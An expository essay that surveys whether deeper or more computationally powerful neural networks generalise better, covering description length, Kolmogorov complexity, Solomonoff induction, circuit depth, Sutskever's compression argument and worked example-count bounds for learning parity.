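# Do more computationally powerful neural networks generalise better?

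## Generalisation, computational power and description length

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a collection of examples. Generalisation is how well the trained network handles new inputs, which is what people build networks to do. Networks with millions or billions of weights generalise well in practice, and researchers still disagree about why. One proposed explanation, from the theory of computation, is that the shortest computer program that fits the data predicts new data best, and that a network capable of more computation can come closer to that program. The machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever has argued along these lines. If this explanation is right,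 deeper or otherwise more powerful networks should generalise better.

### Training error and test error

Training error is a model's average error on the examples used to set its weights, and test error is its average error on new examples. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of an MIT course on deep learning, separates three questions that people often conflate: how good the best available setting of the weights is, how close training gets to it, and how much test error differs from training error. To show why the last question is separate, he describes a filing cabinet that stores every training example with its label, which gives it zero training error but no way to label new examples.

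Real networks can behave like the cabinet. Isola reproduces results from 2017 in which Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on a standard set of photographs in ten categories. It labelled every training image correctly and got about 86% of the test images right. They then shuffled the training labels at random and trained the same network again. Training accuracy again reached 100%, so the training error was the same in both cases, but test accuracy fell to just under 10%, about what guessing gives.

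Statisticians knew about this problem long before neural networks. A polynomial of degree nine or less can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions, but Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that such a curve usually fits a second sample from the same source very poorly. It overfits, meaning that it follows the noise in the first sample as well as the pattern. A straight line fitted to points that follow a curve underfits, and even its training error is high.

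Grünwald's second sample comes from the same source as the first, which makes it an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs from a different source. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, mention image classifiers that tell water birds from land birds by the water in the background. Such a classifier may score well on new photographs from the same collection but misclassify a duck in a field. Similarly, a network trained to add numbers of up to ten digits may fail on twenty-digit numbers. Length generalisation means succeeding on inputs longer than any in training, and a good in-distribution score does not guarantee it.

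### Why data alone cannot settle a prediction

Ebtekar and colleagues also give a small example of how little the data determine the function. An unknown function takes and returns whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. What does it return for 0?

Most people answer 0, because *f*(*x*) = *x* fits the three observations. The cubic *x*³ − 4*x*² − 6*x* + 9 also fits if the arithmetic wraps from 18 back to 0, as a clock's wraps from 12 back to 1, and it gives 9. In total, 19¹⁶ functions fit, about 288 quintillion, since each of the sixteen other inputs can have any of nineteen values. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them give 0 at the input 0, and the same number give each of the other eighteen values, so counting the functions that fit doesn't favour any answer.

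Allowing only a small family of functions makes it less likely that one fits by luck, but family size alone doesn't favour the line over the cubic. There are 361 straight lines in this arithmetic, and only one passes through the three points. Of the 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, 19 pass through the points, and they predict 19 different values at 0. But Ebtekar and colleagues build another family of 361 functions, all those of the form *x*³ − 4*x*² + *ax* + *b*, which contains the cubic and not the line. This second family was rigged, but objecting to it on those grounds requires a prior sense of what a natural family looks like, which the three data points did not supply. Preferring low degree is not a safe general rule either, because rounding down to the nearest ten is a simple operation that low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

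A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the data. It can be a hard restriction, such as allowing only straight lines, or a soft preference. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for soft preferences and illustrates them with a degree-fifteen polynomial trained with a penalty on large coefficients, which is heavier for higher powers. The polynomial can still bend when fitting the data requires it. On three test problems, it did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-fifteen polynomial at every sample size Wilson tried.

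The counting argument holds for any number of inputs and outputs, and its general form is one version of the No Free Lunch theorem. If a function has *k* possible outputs and every function is equally likely, then after any amount of data each output at an unseen input still has probability 1/*k*. No learning method beats guessing on average, so one that does better on some functions must do worse on others. Ebtekar and colleagues show that experience with earlier learning problems does not help either, by treating each earlier problem as a single data point and applying the same count to the next problem.

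The no free lunch theorem assumes that every function is equally likely, which limits its use as a guide to practice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are biased towards that structure. Their argument leaves open which bias is right. The proposal considered here is a simplicity bias, a preference for functions with short descriptions. Stating it exactly requires a model of computation.

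### Circuits, networks and Turing machines

A circuit is a fixed network of simple operations, called gates, with no loops. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a version in which the inputs are bits and each gate computes a function such as AND, OR or NOT of the values it receives. The size of a circuit is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another even when others run in parallel.

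A circuit is a neural network if its wires carry real numbers and its gates multiply, add or replace negative numbers with zero. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works through a tiny example with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first layer takes two steps, multiplying the input by a weight and then replacing a negative result with zero. Each unit in the second layer takes four steps: one to multiply four numbers by weights, two to add the products in pairs, and one to replace a negative result with zero. The output takes three more steps, so the network's depth is nine. Machine-learning researchers more often measure depth in layers than in gates, and they call the number of units in a layer its width, which is four here.

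The designer of a neural network chooses how its units are connected and leaves the weights to gradient descent. Gradient descent starts from random weights, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the training error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. After training, the weights stay fixed. There may well be a setting of the weights that computes some useful function but that gradient descent never reaches, so a result about what a network can represent does not show what training will find.

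Each circuit takes a fixed number of inputs. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, has a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape to read from and write on. It can repeat its rules for as long as necessary, so one program can handle inputs of every length. For example, a program needs only a short loop to check whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. A circuit whose gates combine two bits at a time needs 999 gates to do this for a string of 1,000 bits, and more for a longer string. A universal Turing machine can run any other Turing machine's program.

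Neural networks fall between circuits and universal machines. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding recurrence (feeding a network's output back in) and an external memory turns circuits into universal machines. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider circuits the better comparison for the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, because it passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer, goes back into the model as input and so makes the transformer more like a machine with a loop.

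### Description length

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language. A million zeros written out take a million bits, but the instruction "print 0 a million times" takes 184, at eight bits a character.

Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output on a universal computer. For a million zeros it is tiny. For a million tosses of a fair coin it is almost certainly about a million bits, because the program has to contain the tosses. This again follows from counting, since there are so few short programs that fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. Grünwald explains that the choice of programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the data, though with small samples this constant can outweigh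 everything else. He adds that no program can find the shortest program for every set of data.

Minimum description length (MDL) is a workable substitute. In its simplest form, it chooses the hypothesis *H* that minimises *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to state the data *D* using it. A million tosses of a fair coin take a million bits to record, and no hypothesis reduces that. If the coin instead lands heads one time in five, stating that proportion takes perhaps twenty bits, and a code that exploits it records the tosses in about 722,000 bits.

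The same calculation works for the numbers from 0 to 18. Stating the three observed values takes 12.7 bits. Picking one line out of 361 takes 8.5 bits and determines all three, so the line compresses the data. Picking one polynomial of degree three or less takes 17 bits, more than the observations themselves. MDL therefore selects the line, but only in a language that gives lines short descriptions. In a language built around the rival family of 361, the cubic takes only 8.5 bits and MDL selects it instead, so the inductive bias comes from the choice of language.

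Short descriptions bear on test error through a theorem that Wilson sets out. Suppose that someone fixes a code before collecting the data, and that a hypothesis takes *K* bits in it. With *n* independent examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

where error means the fraction of mistakes on new examples from the same source. With 100,000 examples and δ at 5%, a hypothesis of 1,000 bits can do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new data than on old; for 10,000 bits the allowance is about 19 points. Few hypotheses have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits by accident. The guarantee covers in-distribution tests only, and it is useful only if some hypothesis with a short description has a low training error in the first place.

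Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, keeps every program consistent with the data and takes a weighted average of their predictions, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After a million zeros, the program that prints zeros for ever has a large weight. A program that prints exactly a million zeros and then a one also fits, but it has to specify where to stop, and if that takes ten more bits, its weight is about a thousand times smaller. So the next digit is very probably 0. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, in one sense, no realistic rival does much better.

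No computer can carry out the method exactly. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives an argument, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any such predictor, one can write a program that computes the predictor's probabilities for the next bit, outputs a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 1/2, and repeats. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

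### Three senses of "more powerful"

Sometimes "more powerful" means that a kind of model can represent more functions, as cubics can represent more than lines. That alone is a poor reason to expect better generalisation, because a wider choice of functions includes more that fit the data but disagree elsewhere. Universal approximation theorems show that large enough neural networks can approximate practically any function, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the same is true of histograms, which are not considered especially good at prediction.

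Greater computational power can also mean that a model represents the same functions more briefly, a property called succinctness. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, compare transformers with recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. They prove that for some families of tasks, a recurrent network must be exponentially larger than a transformer to do the same thing. The argument from short programs needs this kind of brevity, although a small circuit is not the same as a short program. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, expects the smallest circuit to predict about as well as the shortest program except, roughly, when the program's running time is much greater than its length. The two can differ there because a loop adds only a few bits to a program however often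 it repeats, while a circuit needs more gates for each repetition.

Finally, a more powerful model may mean one that can carry out more steps in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that in some problems, including physical simulation, each step depends on the last, so adding parallel processors helps little. More layers or a chain of thought let a network carry out more sequential steps. A looped transformer does so without adding weights, by applying the same layers several times.

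Depth affects what a network can represent mainly when the network's size is limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that, without a size limit, a shallow circuit can compute any function of *n* bits by storing the answer to every possible input in a table. For a yes-or-no question about 30 bits, that table has about a billion entries. A deeper circuit may compute the same answers with a few hundred gates. In the argument from short programs, extra depth helps only because it allows this reduction in size.

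## The argument that stronger models come closer to the shortest program

The case for stronger models rests on three premises:

1. The shortest program that fits the data predicts new data best.
2. A more powerful kind of model can express shorter programs for real data.
3. Training finds programs close to the shortest ones that the model can express.

If all three premises are true, more powerful models generalise better. Most researchers who have made this argument defended one or two and assumed the rest.

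The conclusion depends on training, because Wilson's theorem applies to the description that training finds, which may not be the shortest. Suppose that the shortest description fitting some data takes 10,000 bits in a weak kind of model and 1,000 bits in a strong one. If training finds these descriptions from 100,000 examples, the theorem allows error on new data to exceed error on the training data by about 19 percentage points for the weak model and 6 for the strong one. If training instead finds a 20,000-bit description in the strong model, that model's figure rises to about 26 points, which is a worse guarantee than the weak model's.

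### Shallow networks, more units and more examples

In *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*, Bengio (2009) makes an early version of the argument, counting a network's units instead of bits. He calls a representation of a function compact if it has few tunable elements. Tuning each element takes examples, so he expects compact representations to generalise better when the number of examples is fixed. A network that is too shallow for its task needs more elements, sometimes exponentially more, and therefore more examples.

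Multiplying out brackets shows where the extra elements come from. With ten brackets, the product (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*e* + *f*)… takes ten additions and nine multiplications. Written as a single sum of products, it has 1,024 terms, so a learner that gives each term its own coefficient must estimate 1,024 numbers. A learner that gives each variable in the brackets its own coefficient must estimate only 20. Bengio's example is a polynomial computed in layers that alternate between sums and products. The deep version computes a small product such as *x*₂*x*₃ once and reuses it, whereas the same product appears repeatedly in the shallow version.

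Bengio makes a related case against methods that predict mainly from nearby training examples. One such method, the Gaussian kernel machine, needs examples in proportion to the number of times the function goes up and down along some direction. The worst case is parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a string's closest neighbours all have the opposite label. The number of examples needed to reach a given error rate grows exponentially with the length of the string, even though a short loop can compute the answer.

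Bengio cites theorems proving that some functions need far more units at one depth than with one more layer, but he says the theorems do not prove this of the functions AI needs. He also suggests that the right depth may depend on the task. If so, adding layers should help until the network is deep enough for the task, and there is no reason to expect a benefit after that. Counting a network's units is also only a rough substitute for counting the bits needed to describe it, since a large network whose weights repeat has a short description.

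For decades, the obstacle was training. Bengio reports that before 2006 researchers typically got good results with one or two hidden layers (layers between input and output) and consistently worse results with more, except in convolutional networks, which have a special structure suited to images. In a podcast interview reproduced in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever recalled that people believed gradient descent could not train a network with ten hidden layers. He said their mistake was to pay too little attention to the size of the random starting weights. When these are too small, the signal shrinks at every layer. If each layer halves it, about a thousandth is left after ten layers, which gives gradient descent almost no signal to learn from.

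A better choice of starting weights let training make use of a ten-layer network's computational power, but did not change that power. So premise 3 can fail while premise 2 holds, and whether it fails may depend on details unrelated to computational power. Sutskever added that no theorem showed gradient descent should work on deep networks, and that its success was an empirical fact.

### Short descriptions that take a long time to run

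Bengio left open whether real tasks need depth. In *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) conjecture that most of them do need it. They use Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth, the running time of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A million coin tosses have little logical depth, because their shortest program more or less copies them out. Rule 30 is a simple rule for repeatedly updating a row of black and white cells. A very short program can produce its patterns, but computing the millionth row seems to require computing the rows before it.

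A wide, shallow network and a narrow, deep one with the same number of units perform about the same number of operations, but the deep network performs more of them in sequence. Total running time does not capture this difference. Hoang and Guerraoui therefore need what they call non-parallelizable logical depth, which extra parallel processors cannot reduce.

They make three conjectures. The first, adapted from a 1950 estimate by Alan Turing, is that most real data and most problems of interest have a Kolmogorov complexity above a billion bits, which is too much for people to program by hand. The second is that these data and problems also have a large non-parallelizable logical depth. The third is that, among networks of equal Kolmogorov complexity, deeper ones compute functions with greater non-parallelizable logical depth. Together, the conjectures would explain why machine learning beats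 handwritten programs and why deep learning beats shallow learning, since the best programs take too many sequential steps for a shallow network to run.

Hoang and Guerraoui's examples of logical depth are uneven. One is a photograph of a beige, puffy, sad-looking cat sitting on a laptop keyboard, which a person can describe in a dozen words but has to think to visualise. However, those words fit countless photographs, and a program that outputs this one has to specify everything they leave out. Another example is the growth of an organism from its DNA. They put the DNA at a few megabits, which is about right for a bacterium (the human genome is closer to six billion bits), and point out that gestation takes months. This shows that growth is slow, but a faster computation might still give the same result. Fractals and cellular automata such as Rule 30 fit the definition better, although they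 are less like the photographs and text that people train networks on.

Hoang and Guerraoui argue that a long process can leave behind data with little logical depth. Their example is the far future of the universe, which will have gone through an enormous number of steps but have little apparent complexity. They are replying to others who had argued that any algorithm that models physical data should work step by step because physical processes do.

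Hoang and Guerraoui also connect the third conjecture to the open problem of whether P equals NC. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input size. NC is the class of problems that a reasonably small circuit can solve in a number of parallel steps that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC and so are inherently sequential. Hoang and Guerraoui reason that if the two classes were equal, about 30 layers should be enough for a billion-bit input, because the base-2 logarithm of a billion is about 30. Researchers had reported networks that kept improving with more than 1,200 layers, and Hoang and Guerraoui call this strong evidence that P and NC differ.

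This is weak evidence, because NC allows any fixed power of the logarithm. The square of 30 is 900 and the cube is 27,000, so 1,200 layers would be compatible with P equalling NC. The extra layers may also have helped by making training easier. Hoang and Guerraoui acknowledge that nobody had rigorously defined their kind of logical depth, proved that shallow networks cannot compute functions with a lot of it, or measured it in real data. Their paper gives a reason why premise 2 might be true of the world, but does not show that it is.

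### Small circuits in place of short programs

Sutskever began a lecture at MIT, *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018), with premise 1. He said the shortest program that does very well on the data will generalise as well as possible, and described this as a mathematical theorem. The intuition is that a program much shorter than the data must have captured the data's regularities, and that if no program shorter than the data exists, the data are random and have no regularities to capture.

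Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) prove a theorem of this kind for neural networks in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*. The data come from a program in a simple programming language, such as one that checks whether numbers are prime. Of the networks that fit a random sample of such data exactly, the one with the shortest description generalises with high probability. The theorem assumes that somebody has found that network, so it supports premise 1 but does not address premise 3.

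Sutskever told his audience that finding the shortest program is intractable. A small edit to a program, such as a change inside a loop, can alter everything it does, so a search cannot improve a program gradually. He proposed small circuits as a substitute. Gradient descent can adjust a circuit's weights a little at a time, using backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the error. Sutskever called the success of this search "the miraculous fact on which the rest of AI stands".

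Depth matters in this account because it gives a network more time to compute. Sutskever described a 50-layer network as a parallel computer that runs for 50 time steps. Even a modestly sized network with two hidden layers can learn to sort *n* numbers of *n* bits each, although sorting is usually taught as taking about log *n* parallel steps. Two layers are enough because each unit adds up many inputs and compares the total with a threshold, which is more work than an ordinary sorting step. Sutskever concluded that a model has to be worth optimising and possible to optimise, and that deep networks are both. These requirements correspond roughly to premises 2 and 3.

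The argument requires training to find a small circuit, but backpropagation as Sutskever described it searches only for weights that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues' image classifier also fitted randomly shuffled labels, which have no short description. If training does find something close to the smallest circuit when one exists, some further inductive bias must be responsible. Sutskever acknowledged that for some contrived datasets, finding the best weights is intractable even for a tiny network, but said, "We just try gradient descent anyway, and somehow it works."

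Loops are another problem, since a circuit needs a separate copy of the repeated steps for each repetition. Asked after the lecture how to improve language models, Sutskever predicted that one with a thousand layers would be "pretty amazing" if every layer were the same. Repeating the same layer would add steps of computation without adding weights, as in a looped transformer.

### Compressing two datasets together

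Sutskever gave his fullest version of the argument in *An Observation on Generalization*, a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley (listed for 14 August in the workshop programme, reproduced by the blog Nuit Blanche, 2023). The talk was about unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, as a language model does when it learns to predict the next word. Supervised learning, where the examples come with the right answers, has guarantees much like the one Wilson sets out. Sutskever found nothing comparable for unsupervised learning. The training minimises one kind of error, such as error in predicting the next word, but people want the model for other tasks, and it isn't obvious why minimising that error should help with them.

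His answer starts from the equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that predicts a file's symbols better can compress the file into fewer bits, because a code based on the model can record each symbol in about log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave that symbol. A symbol with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten.

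Now take two datasets, *X* and *Y*, and a compressor *C*. A good compressor can use patterns in *X* to shorten its record of *Y*, so compressing them together should take no more bits than compressing them separately:

|*C*(*X*, *Y*)| ≤ |*C*(*X*)| + |*C*(*Y*)|.

The difference between the two sides measures the structure the compressor found in both. One of Sutskever's examples is a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. If *X* is a library of English and *Y* is English in such a cipher, a good enough compressor needs only the key, about 88 bits, to apply everything it learned from *X* to *Y*. If *X* is unlabelled text and *Y* is the task people care about, the same reasoning explains how learning from *X* can help with *Y*.

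Sutskever uses regret to measure whether a learner has got everything useful out of *X*. Regret is the amount by which some other method could have done better. Low regret means that no other method could have got much more out of *X*, though *X* may not have been useful at all, since it might be pure noise.

The ideal compressor, with the lowest regret, is the one that replaces each file with the shortest program that outputs it. For any computable compressor *C*,

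*K*(*X*) ≤ |*C*(*X*)| + *K*(*C*) + O(1),

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on *X* or *C*. The proof is a simulation argument. Write a program that contains the compressed file and the code for *C*, and that recovers the original by running *C* on every possible file until one compresses to the right result. This program outputs *X*, so the shortest program that outputs *X* can't be any longer. Suppose that a compressor whose code takes a million bits shrinks a billion-bit file to 200 million bits. Then the file's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 201 million bits. For a file of 10,000 bits the inequality is useless, because the code for *C* is far longer than the file.

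Sutskever then adapts the ideal to two datasets. The best possible use of *X* is the shortest program that outputs *Y* when it is allowed to consult *X*, and the length of that program is *K*(*Y*|*X*). Neural networks had no good way to consult an entire huge dataset while learning another, but a standard result removes the need:

*K*(*X*, *Y*) = *K*(*X*) + *K*(*Y*|*X*) + O(log *n*),

where *n* is the length of the data. Apart from the small last term, the shortest program for both datasets together already makes the best use of *X* in describing *Y*. So it is enough to put all the data together and compress them. Language-model training comes close to this, because minimising the error in predicting the next word also minimises the number of bits needed to record the text. Sutskever noted that a full account must add the bits needed to record the weights.

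No computer can run the ideal compressor, but Sutskever drew an analogy between it and neural networks. He described a deep network as a little computer with a certain amount of memory and number of steps, and gradient descent as a search over the programs it can run. A bigger network has more memory and can run more programs, including more of the compressors that the ideal would simulate. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, he argued that large networks trained by gradient descent approximate the ideal compressor. He suggested that they do so better as they grow, and that this may be why researchers like big networks.

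The inequality shows that the ideal compressor is at worst nearly as good as any real one. It does not establish that step, because every real compressor could still be far from the ideal. A bigger network can represent more compressors, but training still has to find the good ones. Its weights also take more bits to record, so it has to save more bits on the data to offset them.

### When a new architecture should help

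Sutskever also used simulation in the talk to explain why researchers find it so hard to improve on an existing network design. He argued that the old design can usually simulate the new one without much trouble, so the new one adds little.

Suppose an old design can simulate any network of a new design with 5,000 extra bits of description. Then for every task, the old design's shortest description is at most 5,000 bits longer than the new design's. That difference hardly matters for a model trained on billions of bits. A new design can have a large advantage in description length only if the number of extra bits needed to simulate it grows with the task.

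Sutskever's example was the change from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network stores everything it keeps from earlier input in its hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers. To repeat a thousand random bits, it must hold all of them in that state, and a long enough string won't fit. A transformer can access every earlier symbol. Sutskever speculated that a recurrent network with a very large hidden state might have become as good as a transformer.

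This makes premise 2 more precise. Most changes to a network should make little difference, but the few that remove a real limit on memory or the number of steps should make a large one. It also implies that the benefits end once a kind of model can easily imitate a universal computer. After that, no other kind can express much shorter programs, and further improvement has to come from more memory and time to run them, or from better training. The reasoning covers only what networks can express. Gradient descent may still find very different solutions in two designs that can easily imitate each other, as it did in networks with ten hidden layers under different starting weights.

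### The pixel experiment

Sutskever wanted evidence from outside language, because the abilities of language models have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve compression. Many documents on the internet contain repeating patterns, and a model that has learned how such documents continue will continue a new one in the same way. He therefore turned to iGPT, an OpenAI project from 2020. The researchers converted each image into a long sequence of pixels and trained a transformer to predict each pixel from the ones before it, without labels.

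They then checked whether the transformer had learned anything useful for recognising objects. They fitted a linear classifier to the numbers that one of its internal layers produced for each image, a test called a linear probe. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, models that predicted pixels better also did better on the probe. On ImageNet, a larger and harder collection, the results fell slightly short of the best unsupervised methods of the time.

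The experiment supports the claim that learning to compress images teaches a network things that help with another task. It is much weaker evidence that greater computational power is the reason, because the better models had more weights as well as more capacity to compute, and the comparison did not count the bits needed to record those weights. Sutskever also admitted that his theory does not explain why a *linear* classifier should work so well on a network's internal numbers.

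He also noticed that models trained to predict the next pixel did better on linear probes than models trained to fill in missing pieces using the context on both sides. He guessed that filling in gaps is easier because nearby context usually reveals the answer, while predicting the next pixel sometimes requires understanding the whole image so far. If he is right, what a network learns depends on what it is trained to predict as well as on how powerful it is.

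### Weak search and the comparison with people

In the question session after the Simons talk, Sutskever said the biggest difference between the ideal compressor and a neural network is how they search. The ideal compressor considers every program afresh each time, whereas gradient descent makes small successive changes, and features that a network learns early tend to persist through training. The order of the data therefore matters, which Sutskever took as a sign that gradient descent is a weak search procedure. He said the analogy was "very clearly not universally applicable", though he thought it useful for explaining where unsupervised learning comes from.

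In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever put more emphasis on what networks fail to learn, saying that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He said that another student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, is likely to have the better career. He thought evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but probably not why they learn mathematics and programming so well, since these skills are too recent. He inferred that people have a better way of learning.

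The remark compares models with people, not with weaker models, so it does not contradict the argument about stronger models. But it suggests that making networks bigger had not brought them close to the ideal. Sutskever was talking about the models of late 2025 and gave no measurements. He also said that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think. If they do, computational power might explain part of the difference between people and models.

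### Which evidence tests which premise

Premise 1 is about prediction in general. Testing it means asking whether prediction should favour short programs and which programming language to measure their length in. Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff induction will help much in explaining why deep networks generalise, whereas Ebtekar and colleagues expect it to be fundamental.

Proofs about the smallest network of each kind that can compute a given function are relevant to premise 2. They can show how much smaller a network for that function can be with extra depth or memory, but premise 2 also needs evidence that real data contain functions like it.

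Testing premise 3 requires experiments, such as measuring how complicated trained networks are or looking for tasks with a short solution that gradient descent misses. Ebtekar and colleagues regard the matter as open. They cite a proof that a wide network with random weights tends to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. But they say it is not yet known whether this bias extends to all short programs, or what it means for practical training methods.

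Comparisons between trained models test the conclusion directly, but the results can be hard to interpret. If a deep network beats a shallow one with the same number of weights, it may have found a shorter program, or it may have been easier to train. If it loses, the task may not have needed depth, or training may have failed to use it. Repeating the same layers is a cleaner test because it adds depth without adding weights. Tests of length generalisation can show whether a network has learned something like a loop or only a rule for the lengths it has seen. Measuring the total size of the compressed data and the model's weights shows how short a description training has reached.

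## How much a stronger model of computation shortens descriptions and saves data

A shorter description helps a learner only if it reduces the number of examples the learner needs. Wilson's theorem relates a description's length in bits to the number of examples, but its bound is loose when a hypothesis fits the training data perfectly. For that case, a few lines of algebra give a tighter bound. We can then describe a function in a weak language and in a strong one, and calculate how many examples the shorter description saves.

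### Turning bits into examples

Suppose we fix a code before seeing any data, and the true function takes *K* bits to describe in that code. A minimum description length learner picks the shortest description that fits every example. The true function fits them all, so the learner's choice has at most *K* bits. The learner could still choose a different short hypothesis that fits the examples by luck.

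Let *ε* be the highest acceptable error rate. A hypothesis with a higher error rate than this gets one random example right with probability below 1 − *ε*. It gets *m* independent examples right with probability below (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is less than *e*⁻ᵋᵐ. At most 2ᴷ hypotheses have descriptions of *K* bits or fewer, provided that no description in the code is the beginning of another. Adding up their chances, the probability that any bad hypothesis fits all the examples is below 2ᴷ*e*⁻ᵋᵐ. This is at most *δ* once

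*m* ≥ (1/*ε*)(*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)).

With that many examples, the learner's pick has an error rate of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. Each extra bit of description requires about seven more examples when *ε* is 10%, and about seventy when it is 1%. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) proves a version of this bound and bases most of its results on it.

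The new bound is much stronger than Wilson's where both apply. With a 1,000-bit hypothesis, 100,000 training examples and *δ* at 5%, Wilson's theorem allows about 6 percentage points of extra error. If the hypothesis makes no mistakes in training, the new bound puts its total error below 0.7%. Like Wilson's, the new bound covers only in-distribution tests.

### Parity on 1,024 bits

Parity is a good test because a loop computes it easily. A program can keep a single bit of memory, flip it whenever it reads a one, and return it at the end. Suppose this program is 300 bits long in some programming language.

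A circuit has no loop, so computing the parity of 1,024 bits means repeating the gates for two bits 1,023 times. With AND, OR and NOT gates, the parity of two bits *a* and *b* is (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*), which takes four gates. The full circuit therefore has 4,092 gates. Two bits can record each gate's type, and 13 bits can name each of its two inputs from the 5,116 gates and input bits. That makes 28 bits a gate and about 115,000 bits in all. With a ready-made gate for the parity of two bits, the circuit shrinks to 1,023 gates and about 27,000 bits.

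With *ε* at 10% and *δ* at 1%, the bound gives these figures:

| Description of parity on 1,024 bits | Bits | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Program with a loop | 300 | 2,100 |
| Circuit with two-bit parity gates | 27,000 | 184,000 |
| Circuit with AND, OR and NOT gates | 115,000 | 794,000 |

A better circuit would not change this much. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes the parity of *n* bits needs at least 3(*n* − 1) AND and OR gates, and *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) reworks his proof. For 1,024 bits the minimum is 3,069, exactly the number of AND and OR gates in the circuit above.

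These figures are guarantees, and a learner may need far fewer examples. Suppose a learner knows that the answer is the parity of some subset of the 1,024 bits, but not which subset. Specifying the subset takes 1,024 bits, so the bound is about 7,100 examples. But each example gives a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and the learner needs only slightly more than 1,024 of these equations to solve for it. The circuit learner may also need far fewer than 794,000 examples, so the ratio of nearly 400 between the first and last rows compares guarantees, not measured requirements.

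Pinon and colleagues show that, for some problems, the bound still cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. A *K*-bit program can contain a table of arbitrary answers whose size is proportional to *K*, and no learner can guess an entry it has not seen. Parity is much easier, at least for a learner that can search through all short descriptions, but gradient descent has great difficulty with long parities.

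### What extra layers save

The same function appears in a classic result about circuit depth. The result concerns circuits of AND and OR gates in which each gate can take any number of inputs and each input bit can be used directly or negated. With two levels, the circuit is an OR of ANDs. Each AND has to include all 1,024 bits, because if it left one out, flipping that bit would change the parity without changing the AND's output. So the circuit needs a separate AND for every string with an odd number of ones, and the number of such strings has 308 digits.

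A third level greatly reduces the number of gates needed. The designer can divide the bits into 32 groups of 32, find the parity of each group, and then find the parity of the 32 results. Neighbouring levels of the same type merge, so the circuit fits into three levels with about 140 billion gates. With six levels, the circuit can work in five rounds on groups of four bits, and about 5,400 gates are enough.

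In the 1980s Johan Håstad proved that no design does fundamentally better. With *d* levels, the number of gates must grow exponentially in the (*d* − 1)th root of *n*, which is *n* itself for two levels and its square root for three. His proof fixes most of the input bits at random, which settles the output of every AND gate that receives a zero and every OR gate that receives a one. The bottom two levels become so simple that the order of their ANDs and ORs can be swapped, so the second level merges with the third and the circuit loses a level. The bits that remain free still form a parity problem, and after enough rounds of this the circuit is too shallow to solve it.

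For four decades, nobody could name a function harder for three-level circuits than Håstad's bound implies. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found one.

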